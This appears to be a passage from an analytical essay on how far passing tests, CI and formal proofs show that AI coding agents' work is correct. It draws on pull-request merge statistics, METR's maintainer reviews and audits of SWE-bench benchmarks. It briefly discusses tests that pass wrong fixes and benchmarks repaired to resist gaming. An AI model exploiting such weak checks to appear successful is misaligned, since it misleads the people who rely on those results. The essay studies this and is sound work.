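This project also started from existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details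 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says this meant proving that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. No one could read that much, but no one needs to, because a program called a proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the checker is a small, verified program, so a false proof has almost no chance of getting through. A proof of a million lines is therefore about as trustworthy as one of a hundred lines, while a person reviewing a million lines of ordinary code will miss errors.

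Trying to prove that a program never fails also exposes the inputs on which it does fail. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a bug in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, that could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory when given certain inputs.

But somebody still has to judge whether the proved property is the one users need. The faulty repair to the invoicing program enters 3 April as 4 March but never crashes, so it could pass a proof of this kind. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such mistakes, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools usually miss these mistakes because they rarely cause the failures the tools look for.

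Almost every program should avoid crashing, so the researchers could use the same property for 123 libraries without working out what each one was for. To prove that a program gives the right answers, they need a description of those answers. Sometimes one already exists, and in the same project Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows the published standard for its data format. Other programs depend on details that no published standard covers, such as how a particular company writes its dates.

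A proof also depends on a model of the computer that runs the program. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover code for RISC-V processors and use a simplified description of Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Malte Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a program on x86, a processor family much more widely used but harder to model. That project used AI models guided by human experts. Both projects examined the compiled program instead of its source code, so their proofs don't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

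Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification and the assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to describe some of the company's code in formal terms and got 16 pull requests with fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, they write, but finding them doesn't establish that the code is correct. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can misunderstand what the code is for and then validly prove that the code matches that misunderstanding. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but is not much reassured to hear that a system is formally verified, because people mean very different things by it.

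### What a new product lacks

The agents in these projects worked with definitions of correct behaviour that other people had built up over years. Bun dates from 2021, and the $165,000 for its port doesn't include the cost of writing the tests. A company with an equally large program but few tests could spend the same amount on agents and have much less reason to trust the result. It would first have to write tests against the old program, which agents can help with, and someone would have to decide which existing behaviours to keep.

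Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* argues that existing code is the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day. A new product has no such code. Engineer's Codex lists some of the questions that developers of a new product face, such as how the interface should feel, what should go where on the screen and whether part of the service needs to exist. Developers often find the answers by trial and error. They can then write a test for each answer, but the test won't show whether they chose well.

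Agents can still write most of a new product. OpenAI describes one that started with no human-written code and grew to about a million lines in five months, through roughly 1,500 pull requests, with three engineers directing the agents. Comparing this with Bun's 11 days isn't a fair test of what a strong check contributes, because OpenAI started with an older model, GPT-5, and the two jobs were very different. But Sumner could point to the old program to settle what the new one should do, while OpenAI's engineers had to decide that themselves.

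Successful projects are also more likely to reach the public. Sumner didn't expect the port to work at first, and might have discarded a failed attempt without writing a long article about it. Sumner and Carlini work for the company that makes Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot, so all three had a commercial reason to publicise what their agents could do. Engineer's Codex mentions further rewrites at companies including Shopify and X, again mostly from the companies' own announcements. Teams that abandon a rewrite after a few weeks seldom announce it, so nobody knows how many have given up despite having an equally good test suite.

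## Do checkable kinds of task get merged more often?

Open-source projects leave a fuller record of agents' failures than company announcements do, because rejected pull requests usually stay visible. If automatic checks are a good test of which tasks to give agents, maintainers should merge agents' work more often when a machine can check that kind of task. They do for some kinds of task, but agents have had their best results with documentation, which a machine can hardly check.

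### Collecting the pull requests

Most of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found the pull requests by searching GitHub for the marks each agent leaves. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their changes on branches whose names begin with the agent's name, Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". This method misses changes if a developer removed the mark. It also doesn't measure how closely someone steered the agent, and not all of these agents were unattended.

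Most of the studies use a version of the dataset that contains 932,791 pull requests and ends on 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). Researchers usually work with a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests, from the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. A language model labelled each pull request in this smaller set by purpose, such as bug fix, feature or documentation, using a common scheme for classifying code changes.

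The categories don't record whether a task had an automatic check. "Bug fix", for example, covers both a date that the invoicing program rejects and a button that looks out of place. The data therefore allow us to test the rule only roughly, by comparing task types that usually have a check with types that usually don't.

### Merge rates by type of task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 33,596 pull requests. Maintainers had merged 71% of them, and the rest were closed without merging or still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower selection of 7,156. It included only pull requests that were no longer open, came from projects with certain permissive licences, and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Of these, 69% had been merged.

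Merge rates differ so much between agents that they can distort a comparison between types of task. Codex produced 65% of the pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues studied, and maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's. A type of task can therefore have a high merge rate just because Codex did a lot of it. The middle column of the table corrects for this by giving every type the same mix of agents as the whole dataset.

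| Type of task | Ehsani and colleagues | Same, with equal mix of agents | Pinna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| CI | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Tests | 79% | 71% | 62% |
| Build | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Features | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Restructuring code | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| Chores (routine maintenance) | 69% | 74% | 84% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Performance | 55% | 56% | 55% |

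Ehsani and colleagues give overall rates for documentation, CI, build, bug fixes and performance. The other figures in the first column, and all those in the second, are calculated from their rates for each agent and task type.

Build and CI changes are merged fairly often, as the rule predicts, since running the build or the CI scripts quickly shows whether they work. Performance changes have the lowest merge rate in every column. That also fits the rule, at least where people judge speed by feel, though a merge doesn't show that the software got faster.

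Documentation does not fit the idea that checkable tasks get merged more often. A machine can check little of it beyond links and spelling, yet it has the highest merge rate in the larger dataset and the second highest, after chores, in the smaller one.

Bug fixes are the standard example of a checkable task, but they are merged no more often than new features. Their merge rate is lower in the first column partly because Codex wrote only 54% of the fixes but 69% of the features. With an equal mix of agents, the two rates are the same, as they are in Pinna and colleagues' data.

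The merge rate for test changes depends heavily on which pull requests the researchers include. Codex submitted 2,029 of the 2,356 test changes in the larger dataset, and maintainers merged 84% of Codex's. They merged only 60% of the Codex test changes in the smaller dataset, all of which had received comments. This may be because people comment mainly when they see a problem, or because they find problems only when they look. Either way, tests are less checkable than they seem, because a machine can confirm that a new test passes, but a test that accepts any result would pass too.

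Even the higher merge rate of CI tasks depends on how they are defined. According to *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026), maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed a CI configuration file and 71.8% of the others. The language model had labelled only 411 pull requests as CI tasks, but 2,383 changed such a file. Many of the rest were presumably features or fixes that also needed a change to the CI setup, so the high merge rate seems to apply to pull requests that change little besides that setup.

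### Why documentation does well and bug fixes don't

One possible explanation is the size of the change. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to be larger. In a randomly chosen pair of one merged and one unmerged request, the unmerged one would be larger more often than the merged one, by 17 percentage points. Farrag's literature review, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), cites another study that found larger changes less likely to be merged for every agent it covered. A corrected sentence in a manual is quicker to read than a fix that touches ten files. But neither Ehsani and colleagues nor Pinna and colleagues compared types of task at equal size, so it's unclear how much of the gap size explains.

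Maintainers may also be less strict about documentation, since a bad paragraph won't crash anything. Pinna and colleagues raise this possibility, and agents' work often gets little visible review of any kind. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests, and on 98.2% of those from Codex. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, calculates that 57.7% of the merged pull requests were accepted within six minutes of being opened. In many cases the person who merged the change may also have started the agent, and may have looked at the code before the pull request existed.

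Lax review can't fully explain this, though. Documentation still had a merge rate of 82% in Pinna and colleagues' data, where somebody had at least commented. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper compares agents with human programmers in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers there accepted 76.5% of people's documentation changes and 76.8% of their pull requests overall, so documentation had no advantage when people wrote it. They accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 65% of its pull requests overall. If maintainers were accepting documentation with little review, people's documentation should have had an advantage too, unless the people who submit it are unusually inexperienced.

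Li and colleagues suggest that documentation suits language models because it is mostly ordinary prose and involves little program logic. If so, its high merge rate would be due to what the models are good at, not to automatic checks. Maintainers also accept documentation more often than bug fixes, even though it is much harder to score automatically, which is a problem for the version of the rule based on training.

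Bug fixes may be harder. To fix a bug, an agent often has to find the cause before it can change anything, and a plausible repair in the wrong place will fail. The same comparison found that maintainers of these projects accepted fixes, features and performance work from agents much less often than from people, so high standards for bug fixes can't fully explain the agents' low acceptance rate on them.

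Another possible reason for the bug fixes' low merge rate is that many had no good check. Unlike a SWE-bench task, an ordinary bug report on GitHub may contain only a complaint, so someone has to write a test that reproduces the bug. Agents sometimes do this, and Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that a fix together with a change to the tests was among the most common combinations in pull requests made with Claude Code. But neither of the two main studies recorded which fixes had a test that reproduced the bug. If most lacked one, we could infer little from their low merge rate about tasks that do have a check.

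Some bug fixes also go unmerged because another pull request fixes the same bug. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) studied the 8,106 bug fixes in the larger dataset. Maintainers had merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging, and 8.9% were still open. Of those closed without merging, 22.1% had become unnecessary for this reason. Excluding them would raise the merge rate for bug fixes to about 69%, still far below the rate for documentation.

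### Failed checks and rejected changes

Researchers can also compare changes by their check results rather than by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues retrieved the CI results for the final version of every pull request and counted the failed checks. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each of several characteristics relates to the odds of merging when the others are held fixed. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. For a change with an average chance of merging, 71%, one more failed check would correspond to a 68% chance, and five more to about 53%.

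The link is moderate and doesn't establish that maintainers rejected the changes because of the failures. For example, an agent that stops halfway leaves both failed checks and a change that nobody wants. The number of failures is also a crude measure, because a single mistake that stops the program from building can fail every later check. The analysis also didn't account for which agent or project was involved.

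To find out why maintainers turned changes down, Ehsani and colleagues read through a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, 38 of which had since disappeared. They assigned a main reason to each of the remaining 562:

- 228 had no meaningful response from a person before they were closed
- 142 duplicated other work
- 99 failed CI or tests
- 34 were incorrect or incomplete
- 59 had other reasons, such as a feature that the project didn't want

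CI or test failures account for 18% of all rejections, but for 99 of the 133 where the recorded problem was in the code itself. The second figure may overstate how many of the faults that lead maintainers to reject a change are caught by automatic checks, because a failed check always leaves a record, while a maintainer who dislikes the code may close the page without leaving one. Some of the 228 changes without a response may have been rejected in this way.

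Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, tried to avoid that problem by leaving out pull requests that had only bot reviews and no human comments. They examined 353 rejections from projects with at least 500 stars. Of these, 36% showed a sign of technical failure, such as a failed check or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, including duplicates and inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. The agents differed here too, with technical failures in 48% of Codex's rejections but only 24% of Devin's.

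For bug fixes alone, estimates of how often failed checks lead to rejection vary a lot. Alam and colleagues attribute 18.1% of closed, unmerged fixes to test failures and 2.1% to build failures. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) attribute 6.9% of 306 rejected fixes to CI and test failures. They excluded Codex and found no clear reason for almost half of their sample. In 7.5% of cases, the agent itself had failed, for instance because its session had died.

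Some rejected pull requests were never meant to be merged. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined, five existed only to trigger the automatic checks. A developer who opens a pull request to see whether CI passes, then closes it, has made good use of the check, but the pull request still counts as a rejection in the statistics.

Better checks could have prevented only some of these rejections. A reproduction test can help an agent avoid a wrong fix, but it doesn't help when a colleague has already fixed the same bug or when a maintainer is too busy to look at the result. Differences in merge rates between types of task partly reflect how often these problems occur.

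### Results from later data

The agents in these studies are at least a year older than those of late 2026, so the merge rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The differences in merge rate between types of task may have changed less, and a few studies with slightly newer data allow a partial check of this.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed pull requests by agents in popular Python projects, collected up to 20 November 2025. The researchers used software to group the changes by topic into 24 categories, which are narrower than AIDev's. Changes to CI, builds and dependencies (the outside libraries a program uses) often had merge rates above 90%. Documentation changes and typo fixes also had high merge rates. The rates for user interface changes were mostly between 60% and 80%.

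Changes related to type checking were also less successful, like changes to the look of a page. This is surprising if checkability matters, because a type checker gives a clear result within seconds or minutes, while no such tool exists for the look of a page. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that both kinds of work require understanding how parts of the program fit together, whereas many of the most successful changes only add something or adjust a setting. Their grouping is imperfect, with 87% of a checked sample in the right category.

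A larger and newer release of AIDev gives reason to doubt that the type of task matters much. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used 71,677 pull requests made by six agents up to October 2025, of which 67.6% were merged. They trained a program to predict which ones maintainers would merge. Given one merged and one unmerged pull request, it ranked the merged one higher 83% of the time. Scrambling the information about task type lowered this figure by only half a percentage point, while scrambling the record of how many earlier pull requests each project had received lowered it by seven points.

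Pinna and colleagues had called the type of task a dominant factor, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The new release no longer included the language model's labels, so Yu and colleagues worked out the types from the titles. Their scheme has no separate category for build, CI or performance, and 30% of the pull requests ended up under "other". The program was also given the size of each change, which may carry some of the same information as the type. Even so, the project apparently predicts whether an agent's change will be accepted better than the type of task does.

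Russo's results point the same way. Differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long pull requests stayed open, after controlling for the agent, the size of the change, the type of task and various facts about the project. Projects also differed more in their handling of agents' pull requests than of people's, both in how long the requests stayed open and in how often maintainers rejected them. Checkability could still explain some of these differences if some projects have better tests than others, but Russo didn't measure how good the tests were.

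AIDev has continued to grow. Farrag used a fourth release in October 2026, with pull requests collected up to the end of September, but studied what reviewers say in their comments, not which types of task they accept. Breaking down merge rates by task for 2026 agents would show whether bug fixes are now merged as often as documentation changes as models have improved.

Even that would not test the rule directly, because developers choose which tasks to give to an agent. If they hand over only the simplest documentation tasks but include difficult bugs, documentation will get merged more often even if checks make no difference. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would take similar tasks, provide a good check for a random half of them, and compare the results.

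A merge is also weak evidence that the work is right. Peralta and colleagues found no visible request for changes or correction by a reviewer in 79% of the 364 merged pull requests they examined. Some of those changes were no doubt excellent, but a maintainer could well have merged the wrong repair to the invoicing program within six minutes too, because it is short, easy to read and passes its tests.

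## How often does a green result mean the work is right?

A maintainer who merges a change within minutes may not have looked at it closely, so a better test of green results is to have maintainers review passing changes carefully without telling them who wrote each one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests.

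### Asking maintainers to review passing changes

The changes came from earlier runs of five models on SWE-bench Verified: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 changes for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the held-out tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for more work and gave their main reason. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged at the time.

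The maintainers accepted 68% of these human changes. Since all of the changes had originally been merged, METR attributed the shortfall to variation in reviewers' decisions and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept a model's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share of tasks on which the models passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

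Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted its work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. A change that passed the tests therefore had about a 40% chance of acceptance, or 58% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If they accepted one bad change in ten, 51% of the passing changes would be good instead of 58%. The adjusted figures could also understate how well the agents did, because some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and been more lenient with them.

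Fussy reviewers don't explain the whole gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. When METR counted every passing change that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores. About 85% of the human changes reached that level.

### Wrong work and untidy work

The maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example if it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Rejections for poor quality are weak evidence against the rule, since few people expect tests to check style. The other two kinds of rejection are stronger evidence, because tests are meant to check whether a bug is fixed and whether anything else has broken.

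The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code was notably lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

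The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing the changes, so we can't tell whether pytest's tests are weaker or its maintainer is stricter.

METR gives several reasons to interpret the result cautiously. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't rule out that agents could have produced acceptable changes with more attempts and feedback. The maintainers also had to work without CI, because it no longer ran on the old versions of the projects. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

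The lack of CI matters most for the rule. Brand and Denain pointed out that SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in files that the original pull request touched. A full CI run would probably have caught some of the changes that broke other code, and a linter would have caught some of the poor style. An agent at Stripe gets CI and linter results before anyone reviews its work. METR's study is therefore a better guide to the reliability of a small set of tests than to that of a thorough CI setup.

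CI and review together don't catch everything either. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents in the AIDev dataset and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds that a later pull request had to fix the change were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of the human changes had needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would have.

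### Longer tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier and smaller study with harder tasks. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% of its attempts.

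METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting changes and judged that none was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed. This result is compatible with that of the later study because four is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing changes were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance of finding none among four.

One of those four changes didn't do what the task asked. All four lacked adequate tests, three had missing or incorrect documentation, three had problems with formatting, style or types, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

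Linters and type checkers can find most of the formatting and type problems in seconds, though they couldn't have judged the documentation. If the agent had run the projects' own tools and acted on the results, its changes would have been closer to acceptable before anyone looked at them. So when a change passes the tests but isn't ready to merge, sometimes the task is still suitable for an unattended agent and the team has left out a check it could have run.

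### Newer models

The models in the March 2026 study are now more than a year old. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, which lists its smaller studies, shows no repeat of the study with newer models. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, told readers not to conclude that agents are useless. According to The Decoder, he argued that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap will soon close.

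The study provides little evidence about the trend. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at release. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, fitted several curves to METR's merge rates and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are far too few to support that conclusion.

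The closest thing to a repetition is a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also defined what they would require before merging a solution, and tests and AI judges check those requirements. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

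A change can behave correctly and still be unacceptable. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. A user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The task's criteria therefore rule out this solution.

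Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, reports a similar result from Senior SWE-bench, which tests for both correctness and good taste. The four best models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each solved 34.7% of the tasks. Scores like these show that 2026 models still produce a lot of work that a demanding maintainer would refuse. They don't show whether a pass has become more trustworthy, because a failure can come from wrong behaviour or poor quality. Both benchmarks also use tasks chosen to be difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0 of its benchmark.

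### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified by screening out unfair tasks, but a later audit found that many remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) covers 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

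In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One task was to make the code checker pylint read type information when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a working solution failed if the agent had given its function another name. In 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that wasn't in the task description. For example, a pull request to SymPy fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the task description included only one of them.

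METR found far fewer false fails on the same benchmark. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, for 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be common. A faulty test also rejects valid work only if an agent produces some. METR's sample was small and not random.

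OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could recall the original fix or specific details of the task description for some tasks. An agent that can recall the answer is more likely to be right than it would be on a new bug in a company's private code. By the formula given earlier, a green result on the private code is therefore less trustworthy, even if the tests are equally good.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being labelled broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review put the number at 249. OpenAI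 sorted the faults into four groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the solution that the task doesn't specify | False fail |
| Underspecified task | The tests check a requirement that the task omits and the agent can't reasonably infer | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests don't cover everything the task asks for | False pass |
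| Misleading task | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |

The last row depends on what the person wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description called for one space and the hidden test required two. The failure was false if the project needed one space, but correct if it needed two, in which case the mistake was in the description.

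Three of the four faults mainly cause false fails, so the 30% figure is better evidence about red results than about green ones. Low coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. These figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A test that passes everything leaves no failures to investigate, and the engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged.

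OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement. The audit appeared between mid-June and early July 2026, since The Decoder's article about it refers to a mid-June event as past, and Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, was discussing the audit by 9 July.

### Counting errors in both directions

Other researchers confirm that SWE-Bench Pro had serious problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of the tasks impossible to solve as written. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* covers a May 2026 study by Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong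 solutions and rejected 24% of the right ones.

Under the formula, these two error rates mean that if an agent is right half the time, about 90% of its green results would be right, but so would about 21% of its red ones. If it is right only 10% of the time, the figure for green results falls to 50%. That is close to the figure for the made-up check used earlier, which passed 10% of wrong work. These figures depend on the AI judge being right, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in finding fault with its rival.

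Datacurve reported much lower error rates for its own tests, which accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of right ones. But *Veritas* (2026), published in November, describes a deliberate search for weaknesses in the tests. The researchers removed one block of changes from the correct solution to each of 106 DeepSWE tasks. In 36 tasks, an incomplete solution still received full marks. Both findings can be true, since agents may rarely leave out those particular pieces.

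The same distinction applies to false fails, where tests reject valid work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. Two AI systems looked for requirements in the tests that were missing from the task description, then wrote solutions that followed the description but differed from the original solution on that point. In 1,091 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected such a solution. This figure measures how many tasks have tests that can reject valid work, not how often they do, because an agent may happen to choose the solution that the tests expect.

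Repairing these faults takes a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned version of the benchmark from October. Its developers discarded 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391 others, partly to make the tests harder to game. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the problems that AI agents had flagged, or about 33 minutes for each original task. That is a long time to spend on the check for a bug that might take an hour to fix, though a team can use a good test for years.

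### Why wrong fixes pass

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in developers' tests. Some tests don't run all the code that a change affects, and others run it but don't check its results closely enough.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) has an example of the first kind from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to display on a page. `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links, relies on the output of `escape()`, so it needed a matching change. The developers' tests checked only `escape()`, so an agent could pass them all without changing `urlize()`.

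The original tests for the invoicing bug have the second weakness. Testing the dates 31/12/2025 and 05/05/2025 runs every line of the wrong fix, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. The wrong fix still passes, so high coverage can't rule out a false pass.

One way to find such cases is to compare an agent's fix with a trusted one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduces PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which two versions of a program behave differently. A person can then decide whether the difference matters. This works well for auditing a benchmark, where a correct fix already exists, but a team with a new bug has no trusted fix to compare against.

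### From benchmarks to a team's own CI

Most of these figures come from benchmarks, whose tests were written alongside a particular fix. OpenAI thinks these tests are often too strict because they were meant to confirm that specific fix. Their writers and reviewers already knew what the fix was for and had often discussed it at length.

The same is true of most tests in a company's CI, but overly strict tests are likely to do less harm there than on a benchmark. An agent on a benchmark can't see the held-out tests, so it can't know that they call a function named `get_annotation`. In the company's repository, it can read the existing tests and the error messages, and correct the name on its next attempt. The team can also tell the agent what the test requires, and has no reason to hide the solution. Repairs to the SWE-Gym tasks had to add missing requirements without giving away the solution,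 and only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

False passes may be more of a problem. Developers write tests for the mistakes they expect colleagues to make. Nobody at the invoicing company would read 03/04/2025 as 4 March, so nobody thought to test for it, but an agent that doesn't know the company writes the day first might well make the mistake. When a new bug is reported, a company's existing tests usually pass before the fix as well as after it, because a failing test would already have turned CI red. Until someone writes a test that reproduces the bug, a green result shows at most that the change hasn't broken anything the tests cover.

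The agent can write that test itself, but agents' tests are often weak. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests from AIDev. In 80.2% of them, the code that decides whether a result is correct was weak or missing. Some of those changes may have edited only another part of a test file that already had good checks, so the figure is not the share of tests that are useless. In their benchmark, Lu and colleagues run the agent's new tests on the original code, where the tests have to fail. This catches a test that accepts anything, but not one that is merely lax.

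Ordinary CI also has errors that benchmark designers try to remove. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) found that 25% of failed CI jobs were flaky in a sample of 80 projects at the telecommunications company TELUS. An unattended agent that treats such a failure as a bug in the code may change correct code. Rerunning the job often solves the problem, but it can also hide a real but intermittent bug.

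A green result can come from a check that never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that decided whether a company could release its software. The gate reported a pass although one part had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. The remedy was to add a third result, "unable to determine", and treat it as a failure. It isn't clear how common this is. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites a study of 142,387 CI jobs in 81 industrial projects, in which developers reran 11% of the jobs marked successful. That suggests they often doubted a green result, though developers also rerun jobs for other reasons.

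Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* claims that tests stricter than the stated task are even more common in companies' own backlogs than in the benchmark. Faros AI is promoting graded scoring as an alternative to pass-or-fail tests, so its claim needs independent support. A team can get a better estimate for its own code by asking an experienced colleague to review a few dozen recent changes that passed CI, without saying who wrote them. The sample should include some human-written changes, as METR's did, to show how many of those the reviewer would reject.

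## What happens when the agent works towards the check itself?

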